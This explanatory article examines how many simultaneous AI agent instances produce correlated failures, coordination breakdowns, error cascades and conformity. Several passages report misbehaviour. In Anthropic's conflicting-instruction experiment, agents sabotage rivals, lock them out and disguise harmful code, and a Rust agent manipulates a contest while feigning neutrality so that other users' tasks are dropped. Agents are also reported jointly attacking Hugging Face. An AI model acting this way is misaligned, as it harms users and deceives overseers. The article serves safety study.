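# Many AI instances at once: what tests of a single instance cannot show

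## What does a test of one AI instance leave out?

Population effects in AI are outcomes that appear when many copies of AI models run at the same time, and that a test of one copy does not show. Some are mundane, such as a server that collapses because dozens of programs query it at once. Others resemble problems from economics or epidemiology, such as prices that creep upward among competing sellers or a false statement that passes from one copy to the next. Population effects matter for AI safety because developers mostly test one copy at a time and then run a great many.

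A *model* is a trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An operator can start any number of *instances* from one set of weights. Each instance is a running session with its own *context*, which is the instructions, documents, messages and earlier steps that the model takes as input at that moment. An *agent* is an instance that has tools and acts over many steps toward a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes how an agent works as a loop: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context for the next round.

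A *population* is all the instances, of one model or several, that can affect one another. The instances need not exchange messages. Reid and colleagues count a shared file system as a link between agents, so two agents that read and write the same folder form a multi-agent system. Populations grow easily because copying a model is cheap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that developers can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances, yet today's systems are "developed and tested in isolation".

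### How a usual safety test works

*Risky-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help with everyday tasks, shows the standard procedure. One agent carries out a task scenario. The benchmark records the agent's full sequence of actions, and an automated grader checks it against a written safety rubric. The main result is the attack success rate, which is the share of tasks in which an attack got the agent to violate the rubric.

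Most safety tests have this form. The tester draws N tasks from a fixed collection, runs one instance on each, gives every run a harm score h (say 1 for a violation and 0 for none) and reports the average:

(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

That number estimates how often a single instance does harm on tasks of that kind. Using it to predict harm in deployment requires assuming that the tasks in use resemble those in the test, and that the harm from a run depends on that run alone, no matter how many other instances are running or what they are doing. Medical statisticians make a similar assumption in drug trials, that one patient's pill does not change another patient's outcome, and they know it fails for vaccines. AI testers mostly leave the assumption unstated, because nothing can violate it when only one instance is running.

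A forecast based on a test of one instance can fail in four ways. The first is volume, because an act too rare to show up in a test becomes nearly certain once enough instances run. The second is correlation. Copies share weights and often much of their context, so they tend to fail at the same time and in the same way. The third is interaction, where agents respond to one another or draw on the same limited resource, and produce results that none of them would produce alone. The fourth is feedback, where what instances produce changes what later instances receive as input.

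Of the things a single-instance test leaves out, volume poses the least challenge to the logic of testing. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a customer's files once in a million runs. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing this. Ten million runs in deployment will produce around ten deletions, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 22,000. The test measured the right quantity, but on far too small a sample. A tester with a good estimate of the failure rate could multiply it by the number of runs to get the expected number of deletions.

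An average error rate is misleading when copies' errors are correlated, because it doesn't show whether they fail at the same time. A thousand copies that are each wrong 1% of the time get the same score whether they err independently or all together. If they err independently, about ten are wrong at any given moment, and the other 990, or a person comparing their answers, have a fair chance of catching the mistakes. If they all err together, then 1% of the time every copy is wrong and no correct copy is left to disagree.

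Real populations are probably closer to the second case. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that only context, surrounding software and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Anthropic expects more variety outside its own experiments, where agents will have different histories and will not all run on its models.

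More solo runs do not help to measure the effects of interaction and feedback, because those effects never occur in a solo run.

### An agent that polls too often

In a hypothetical test, an agent has to find out when a job on a server is finished, so it asks the server 30 times a second. The server can handle 1,000 requests a second. The agent uses 3% of that capacity, gets its answer and finishes the task, so it would not lose points under any rubric.

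Now 45 such agents share the server. They send 1,350 requests a second, 35% more than it can handle, and jobs begin to fail. All 45 would have passed if they had been tested beforehand, one after another.

It is hard to say which agent is at fault. Any 33 of them could have run together safely, at 990 requests a second, but a 34th would have raised the total to 1,020, over the limit of 1,000. Shutting down any 12 agents fixes the problem. Reid and colleagues say that failures in multi-agent systems cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so the system is what needs governing. The safe polling rate for each agent is 1,000 requests a second divided by the number of agents, so it cannot be worked out by examining one agent alone.

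The other three mechanisms could also appear in this example. If only one agent in a hundred polled this way, it would take about 3,400 agents to overload the server, and the cause would be volume. If the 45 agents came from different developers and only a third of them polled this way, that third would send 450 requests a second and the server would probably cope. With 45 copies, it fails because they all chose the same method. If each agent also reacts to a refused request by polling twice as often, demand rises to 2,700 requests a second, which is feedback.

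In a laboratory experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that polled 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict dynamics such as collusion and cascading failure. That is too strong, at least for polling. The log of the solo test contains the figure 30, and anyone who also knew the server's capacity and how many agents were planned could calculate whether the agents would overload it. But the test's score leaves out that figure, and testers seldom know which resource agents will share or how many agents will share it. The claim is more plausible when agents respond to one another, as in a negotiation,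 because a solo run then gives no figure to multiply by the number of agents.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) calls present safety methods "pointwise" because they govern how one instance responds to one input. It argues that a system made entirely of compliant models can still behave unsafely as a whole. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The polling arithmetic shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen or how bad they are.

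A failure in a group of agents is not always caused by the group, which makes it hard to gather evidence of what a single-instance test leaves out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, separates failures that would be the same without interaction, failures that interaction makes worse and failures that exist only because of it. It adds a class of security properties that have meaning only when several principals (the people or organisations for whom agents act) are involved. If an attack has a single-principal counterpart, telling these kinds of failure apart requires running the same attack against one principal's system as a control. The survey lists six evaluations that make this comparison. Others show that an attack on a group works, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one agent.

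### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues produced the most widely used classification of multi-agent failures. They sort failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives agree.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. The report's own experiment used two versions of GPT-3.5. One was trained on US driving conventions, where drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, where they pull to the left. Unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The mixed pair failed in 31 of 40, although each driver was following its own rules correctly.

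*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but leave room for mutual gain. This is broader than the everyday meaning. It requires no hostility and covers any result in such a setting that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models of 2024 sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. The overload of the invented server is also conflict if the 45 agents work for different owners, because all of them would do better at 20 requests a second each. If they all work for one owner toward one goal, the same overload is miscoordination.

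*Collusion* is cooperation that the public or the operators do not want. The standard case is sellers acting together to keep prices up, and the report's example is pricing software at German petrol stations.

Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, conditions that can cause any of these failures largely regardless of the agents' goals.

| Risk factor | How it does damage | Example in the report |
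|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not, which invites deception and failed bargains | A trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections change the behaviour of the whole group | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly; correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
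| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of developers and users, favour agents with unwelcome traits | Over simulated generations, cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among Claude agents and declined among GPT-4 agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off runaway loops | In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes; trading algorithms contributed |
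| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can call off | The Soviet Perimeter system, designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | No case with advanced AI agents; the report's analogy is a termite colony building a mound |
| Multi-agent security | Numbers and connections create new ways to attack and new things to attack | Two models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for single models |

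This sorting only partly matches the four ways a forecast can fail. Correlated failure falls under network effects, and feedback falls mostly under destabilising dynamics. Pure volume is missing because the report excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of the risks had not yet emerged, and their 13 case studies support this. Seven summarise earlier research, and three report the group's own small experiments. Only three are historical events (the petrol stations, the flash crash and Perimeter), and none of those involved a language model.

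This has changed since then, but unevenly. Anthropic has produced overload, collusion and sabotage in experiments with much newer models, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be running in isolation jointly attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Ordinary business use seems less prone to such problems. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in several industries, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. The main exception is coding tools that start their own helper agents. Agents working for different people in a company do meet by accident in shared documents, calendars and codebases, which is how the polling agents met.

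### Situations that do not exist until deployment

Two systems can behave identically in every situation on a tester's list and still behave differently in one that is not on it. Testers therefore cannot tell from a clean record alone what a trained system will do in untested situations. The natural reply is to lengthen the list until it covers everything the system will meet in use.

That reply is much weaker when many instances run at once. In use, an instance will also meet other instances and the things they have written, changed or used up. No list of solo tasks, however long, can include "44 other copies are polling this server", because that situation arises only when the copies run. Hammond and colleagues name the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distributional shift, the gap between the conditions a system was trained for and those it operates in.

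The number of possible situations also grows very fast with the number of agents. If each of 45 agents can do one of two things, there are about 35 trillion combinations. Sometimes nearly all of them are equivalent. The server, for example, is affected only by how many agents poll heavily, so there are only 46 cases and a tester could run every one. In a negotiation or a shared codebase, it matters which agent did what and in which order, so a tester can't reduce the cases this way.

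The polling agent is in one respect a poor illustration of the argument, because it does the same thing among other agents as it did alone, and only the consequences change. The argument is stronger when agents change their behaviour in response to others. Anthropic's agents, for example, turned to sabotage when they found rivals undoing their work. A solo run of the same job would have given them no occasion to do so.

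A tester can recover some of this with one instance by writing the other agents' messages into its context and watching how it reacts. But the tester has to guess what the other agents would have sent, and scripted messages don't change in response to the instance's replies. These problems have led to proposals to test whole populations, but those tests would have a limit too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week trial in which researchers tried to break a set of live agents, states that in safety work generally, a single counterexample demonstrates a vulnerability, while demonstrating robustness takes extensive positive evidence. For example, a trial with 33 agents on the invented server would have gone well.

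## How do copies of one model behave when they share a machine, a queue or a codebase?

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices because, given the same context, they compute practically the same probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The surrounding software then picks one for each copy separately, usually with some randomness, so their outputs can still differ. But if one option has most of the probability, most copies will pick it.

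In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 30 agents running on one model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each needed a name for its *branch*, a separate line of work in the project's version history. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". Agents can choose the same name without exchanging messages. If the model picks that name 60% of the time, 30 independent picks would produce it 18 times on average.

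Open-ended work showed the same pattern. In a writing workshop, several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although their instructions didn't suggest a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

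When copies of a model behave alike, it causes harm if they share a resource, as in Anthropic's overloaded job queue, but not if they only give their stories the same title. An agent that polls constantly gets its job through only if few other agents do the same.

Acting alike also hurt the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more reward in any single round, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The agents could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Acting alike didn't have to lead to this result, since they could all have cooperated instead.

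Anthropic expects more variety in real use, but still thinks that agents facing the same situation will behave much more alike than people would. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that Anthropic released no formal paper or code. The experiments are good evidence that copies can converge this strongly, but they are not a reliable guide to how often this happens.

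### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose that n instances each do one task and that each has probability p of failing. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two instances. It is 0 if one instance's failure gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is np, whatever r is. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

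np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula adds two kinds of terms. Each of the n instances contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of instances contributes a covariance, rp(1 − p). In a large population the pairs vastly outnumber the instances, so the covariances make up most of the total even when r is small.

With 1,000 instances and a failure rate of 1%, the expected number of failures is 10. If r = 0, the standard deviation is about 3, so an operator who can handle 25 failures at once will almost never face more. If r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. When failures are independent, the share of instances that fail approaches 1% as the population grows. At r = 0.1, the standard deviation of that share stays above about 3 percentage points, however many instances there are.

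Two copies can make separate random picks and still have correlated failures, because some situations are harder than others. Let q be the probability that a copy fails in a particular situation. It may be near zero for most inputs and near one for an input that contains a trap. If all the copies face the same situation at once, then

r = (variance of q across situations) / [p(1 − p)]

If q is 1% in every situation, r is 0, and if q is 100% in one situation out of a hundred and zero in the rest, r is 1. A tester can therefore estimate r without running a population, by running one model many times on each task and measuring how much the failure rate varies between tasks. A benchmark that runs each task once and reports only the average can't provide this estimate. The estimate still depends on the tasks including the situations that cause failures, and on knowing how many deployed copies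 will face the same situation together. A thousand copies doing unrelated work for different customers could have an r close to zero despite having identical weights.

Even a correct r is incomplete. The table shows four ways 1,000 instances can average 10 failures per occasion, with every instance doing one task on each occasion.

| r | Most occasions | Bad occasions | How often bad occasions come | Standard deviation |
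|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 10 fail | None | Never | 3 |
| 0.1 | None fail | About 109 fail | 1 in 11 | 32 |
| 0.1 | About 9 fail | All 1,000 fail | 1 in 991 | 32 |
| 1 | None fail | All 1,000 fail | 1 in 100 | 99 |

The two middle rows have the same failure rate, the same r and the same standard deviation. An operator who can cope with 200 simultaneous failures is safe in the first but loses everything about once in a thousand occasions in the second. The correlation between pairs doesn't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in how often the whole group fails.

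### How far mixing models helps

Running several different models instead of copies of one protects against shared weaknesses only to the extent that the models' errors are uncorrelated, and the measured correlations are high.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. When every pair of errors has the same correlation r, averaging n answers removes only as much random error as averaging n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. By this formula, 30 answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers, and 30 from one model to about 1.1.

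Larger models have shown the same problem in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Some of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for all models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reduces this effect by looking only at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measuring how often they picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

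Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face data, having the same developer raised agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more with one another on their errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Theirs, called CAPA, is

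(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, computed from the probability each assigns to every option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 is the maximum. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

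A flawed test could produce some of this pattern. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as a shared error. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so better models would be more likely to choose the same ones. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their trend and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old.

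*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a preprint by a researcher at the company KAIKAKU, covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Among 15 models answering a mix of fairly easy questions, the correlation between failures was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing models from different developers therefore lowered the correlation only slightly. At a correlation of 0.46, the formula for averaging implies that even an unlimited number of different models is equivalent to only about two independent ones.

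Chen also measured how often every model fails on the same question, which is the quantity that separates the two middle rows of the table. Across 67 models, this happened on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen compared this with a standard statistical model of shared error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) writes that model as

Z = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ

where U is a factor common to all the AI models, ξ is noise particular to one of them, and ρ sets how much the common factor counts. An AI model errs when its Z falls below a threshold. With ρ fitted to the measured correlations between pairs, the formula predicts that all 67 will fail together on 2.1% of problems. The observed rate was about two and a half times that. Seventeen problems are few, and the plausible range for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, but all of that range lies above the prediction.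 Anyone who works out the risk of total failure from pairwise correlations is likely to get a number that is too low.

Voting among different models has had mixed results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that in one earlier experiment, a majority vote among three independently generated versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models gave less than half the gain in reliability expected if the models failed independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time and could outvote those that were right.

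That last result suggests it would be better to use a mixed group by sending a question to a person whenever the models disagree. One differing answer is enough to trigger this check, whereas a vote needs a majority. The check fails when every model gives the same wrong answer.

Accuracy can also matter more than variety. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates for every job. In a fuller simulation, where firms had limited places and applicants chose among offers, firms did best when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate than randomly chosen ones but more alike. Applicants who found jobs got closer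 to their first choice when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

The case for variety is stronger when one model checks another. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that monitors should come from a different model family than the agents they watch. Agents in one company often read the same codebase or website. If something in that material makes one copy misbehave, many others may do so too without coordinating, and a monitor built on the same model could share the weakness. The measurements above support this only indirectly, because they cover wrong answers to questions, not how strongly misconduct correlates between model families. The small gap Chen found between developers is also a reason not to expect too much from using a different model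 family for the monitor.

### Sharing a codebase

Copies working on the same software project have many chances to interfere with each other's work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line program that translates C code into machine instructions. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had each agent claim a task by writing a lock file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the later one choose another.

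Running agents in parallel worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was in effect a single large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the Linux files and giving each agent's version of the new compiler a different random selection of the rest. The agents, though still copies of one model, then ran into different bugs.

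Anthropic's search for security flaws went more smoothly for a similar reason. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil any other agent's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw, so identical weights and instructions don't always lead to identical work. Using the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that searched separately in assigned places found 21. But the comparison is uneven, because the group processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere. Within the places assigned to the separate agents, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient.

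To see how agents behave when they depend on one another, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. It compared five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It measured coordination in two ways. The first was the share of *pull requests* (proposals to add changes to the project's main version) that the agents merged. The second was code sharing, or how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents. Code sharing is zero for an agent that works only on files no other agent touches.

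Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but rarely got their changes accepted. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they completed few of them. Their proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

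The older models' trouble was what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, because every agent had the same goal. The share of merged proposals fell as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, most steeply for the two older models, so a trial with 10 agents would have overestimated the share for 80.

Despite the high merge rate, all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Anthropic also tried assigning roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* plausibly attributes the second result to the chief executive existing only as text in the prompt. That agent could not cancel another agent's work, control the budget or keep an authoritative list of tasks. Carlini's locks were much cruder than a management structure, but the version-control software enforced them.

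It is hard to know how often agents collide in ordinary programming. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) cites a collection of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents across 61,000 projects. It argues that such records miss the period before a pull request exists, when two agents may pick the same task or repeat a fix another has already made.

Some conflicts also remain undetected after a merge. Version-control software can detect that two agents changed the same line, but not that one agent changed how a function works while another wrote new code relying on the old behaviour. A benchmark that tests each agent's change separately would pass both changes. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) is a benchmark that combines changes independent agents made in parallel and that merge without any textual conflict, then runs hidden tests on the combined program. It also tests agents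 that can see the others' finished changes, to measure how many failures come from outdated information.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also have goals that cannot all be met, which makes conflict more likely than miscoordination. Anthropic set up three copies of a Claude model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine. One was to use the programming language Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

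Although nobody had told them to attack anything, every model Anthropic tested quickly treated the other agents as deliberate saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work and disguised harmful code as someone else's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by a company that sells tools for checking AI-written code, gives second-hand figures of 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6 for the share that ended by force. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and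 Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic classified each episode by how it ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked out its rivals, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models which are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner. It says the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

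The set-up made sabotage easy. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrative rights, a combination that should be rare in normal use. Without those rights, the agents could not have locked one another out. The percentages therefore show what copies of one company's models do once such a conflict has begun, but not how often one begins.

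A truce can also leave users worse off than they realise. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide, which is probably the best available outcome when three instructions contradict one another. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest over which language ran the program fastest. The Rust agent proposed criteria that it expected to favour Rust, while taking care to appear neutral. The other two accepted the result and gave up the work their users had assigned. Anthropic scores such an episode as a truce, although two of the three users did not get what they had asked for and none had agreed to the contest.

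## How do mistakes and majority opinions spread through a group of agents?

Even without conflict, agents can damage one another's work by believing what other agents write. In an *error cascade*, one agent makes a mistake, and others accept it and build on it. Unlike correlated failure among copies, a cascade needs only one agent to go wrong at the start.

Suppose four agents are designing a cabinet for outdoor electronics.

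1. The first agent misreads a data sheet and writes in the shared notes that a component tolerates 90°C. The real limit is 60°C.
2. The second agent takes 90°C from the notes, designs the ventilation around it and repeats the figure in the design document.
3. The third agent, writing a safety summary, finds 90°C in both the notes and the design document. Two sources agree, so it treats the figure as confirmed.
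4. The fourth agent, a reviewer with the same weights as the others, compares the three documents, finds no contradiction and approves the design.

If a second agent copies a figure from the first, a third agent that treats their agreement as confirmation counts one source twice. Suppose each agent misreads 5% of the figures it reads from a data sheet. If the first two had read the sheet separately and made independent errors, both would be wrong at most 0.25% of the time. Because the second agent only copied the figure, the chance that both are wrong is still 5%, at least twenty times as high as with independent readings.

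The reviewer could have gone back to the data sheet, but a copy of the same model may misread the same line. If the reviewer repeats the first agent's mistake in 60% of cases, 3% of all figures will still be wrong after the review. A reviewer that only compares the team's documents with one another would catch none of these mistakes.

A false claim also becomes more convincing as more agents repeat it. If each agent that repeats it has a probability b of persuading a newcomer, and these chances are independent, then k agents persuade the newcomer with probability

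1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

With b at 30%, three agents succeed 66% of the time and six succeed 88%. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models cascades with a similar formula. The experimenters planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a workflow and tracked the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, the share rose in steps. Because the experimenters planted the error, the results don't measure how often agents make errors on their own.

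Mistakes can pass down a chain of agents, or a majority can impose them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting example of each. In the first, later agents in a chain never checked whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the chain still produced a confident probability. In the second, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and a correct minority view disappeared.

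### What goes wrong in agent teams

Several later studies classify failures with a scheme that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected traces, the full logs of what agents did and wrote to one another, from seven popular frameworks for running teams of agents. Working with expert annotators, they closely analysed 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure. The annotators' agreement was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the larger collection of 1,642 traces.

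The 14 kinds fall into three classes:

| Class | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats steps or loses the history of the conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | A conversation restarts for no good reason |
| Verification | 23.5% | Nobody checks the output properly |

"Misalignment" here means that agents are working at cross purposes, not that they have harmful goals. The percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often teams fail. They also don't measure how common cascades are, because a cascade can involve more than one class of failure. In the cabinet example, the reviewer's approval is a verification failure, but the error had already passed through two other agents.

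The scheme fits teams whose agents share one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information. Each of these agents keeps its own context, so repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations don't arise in the same form. Other failures arise only when agents work for different people or can't all see the same information.

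*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification, based on multi-round conversations that ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to study how errors survive discussion. But the same faults may also occur in conversations that end in a correct answer, in which case their presence alone wouldn't predict failure.

### Whether team structure contains errors

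*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, so each agent in a larger team had a smaller share.

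| Structure | How it works | Trace-level error amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Works alone | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Agents work separately; their outputs go into one answer without comparison | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the work, and members also talk to one another | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
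| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks the results | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 for trace-level amplification is an estimate, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that the agents made seventeen times as many mistakes. The last column, calculated from the share of tasks solved, shows that independent agents failed only 18% more often than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

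Even as a measure of extra work, the figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents have the highest amplification, although they exchange no messages and Kim, Gu and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. In the study's statistical model of performance, amplification had no significant effect when other factors, such as efficiency, were controlled for.

The study's counts of factual errors are easier to use. Teams whose members checked one another, or had a lead agent checking them, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams whose members worked independently made 4.6% more. A lead agent was especially good at preventing omissions, where an agent fails to use something already established. Omissions fell to 8.3% with a lead agent, from 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent.

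More communication did not always help. In hybrid teams, agents passed rounding mistakes to each other, and numerical errors rose to 26.4%, compared with 21–24% for a single agent. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, were 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones.

Checking therefore reduced factual errors but raised the average share of tasks solved only slightly, if at all. The fixed budget is a likely reason, because every message an agent writes or reads leaves less of it for the task.

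### Giving in to a majority

An agent may abandon a right answer because the others agree on a different one. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this *conformity* with a design modelled on the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people. A model sees six other agents' answers to a multiple-choice question, all scripted by the researchers, and then gives its own.

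Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 reasoning questions. Each model first answers them alone, and then in several group conditions. The main measure is

conformity rate = (questions right alone but wrong in the group) / (questions right alone)

The table gives this rate for three conditions designed to mislead the model. The average covers the largest model from each of five series.

| Condition | What the six agents do | Average | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
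|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance | All give the same wrong answer | 23.5% | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Trust | Give right answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one | 31.3% | 37.9% | 15.3% |
| Doubt | Give wrong answers in earlier rounds, then the right one | 47.2% | 26.6% | 43.2% |

In the doubt condition, the majority is right, and the model was also right when it answered alone. In the group, it still got almost half of these questions wrong, apparently because its peers had been unreliable before. This is better described as distrust, though Weng and colleagues count it as conformity. The rate also includes any answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked the question again, so not every lost answer is due to the group.

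Breaking up the majority usually helped. In the doubt condition, Llama 3 70B lost 69.9% of its correct answers when all six agents agreed, and 32.6% when only three did. Qwen2 72B was an exception in the trust condition, where a single dissenter raised the share of correct answers it lost from about 30% to 39.9%.

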